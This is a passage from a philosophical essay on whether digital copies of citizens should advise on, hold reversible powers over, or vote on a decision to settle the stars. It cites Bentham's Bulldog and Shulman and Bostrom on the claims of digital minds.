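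If the successors only give advice, the people who will live with the decision still make it, but they may ignore the advice. As Bentham's Bulldog observes, people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Advisers can also have too much influence. If the successors answer a critic's objection a day after it is published, they will have had 2.7 years to prepare. The organisers might have to slow them to normal speed during public debates.

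The successors might also receive limited powers that the public could take back. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that any early transfer of power to AIs be reversible through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. This would work for a research budget or a trial colony on the Moon, but not for ships that nobody can recall, so launching those needs a separate decision.

### Copying everyone

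If the technicians copied all forty million adults, Clara would have a successor of her own and could ask it why it had changed its mind. Nobody could complain of being left out. But copying everyone might not close the 30-point gap between the successors and the public. A copy of Clara would also need her permission, just as a copy of Ruth needs Ruth's.

The drawbacks would be far greater, because the copies would live a total of 12 billion years, and at the end there would be forty million additional people with interests of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines the prospect that mass-produced digital minds could have far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. The copies might reasonably say that they were now citizens who wanted to represent themselves rather than anyone else.

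Suppose the country agreed and gave the successors the vote. Then 24 million originals and 12 million successors would favour settling the stars. That makes 36 million out of 80 million, or 45 percent, so the proposal would now lose even though none of the originals had changed their minds.
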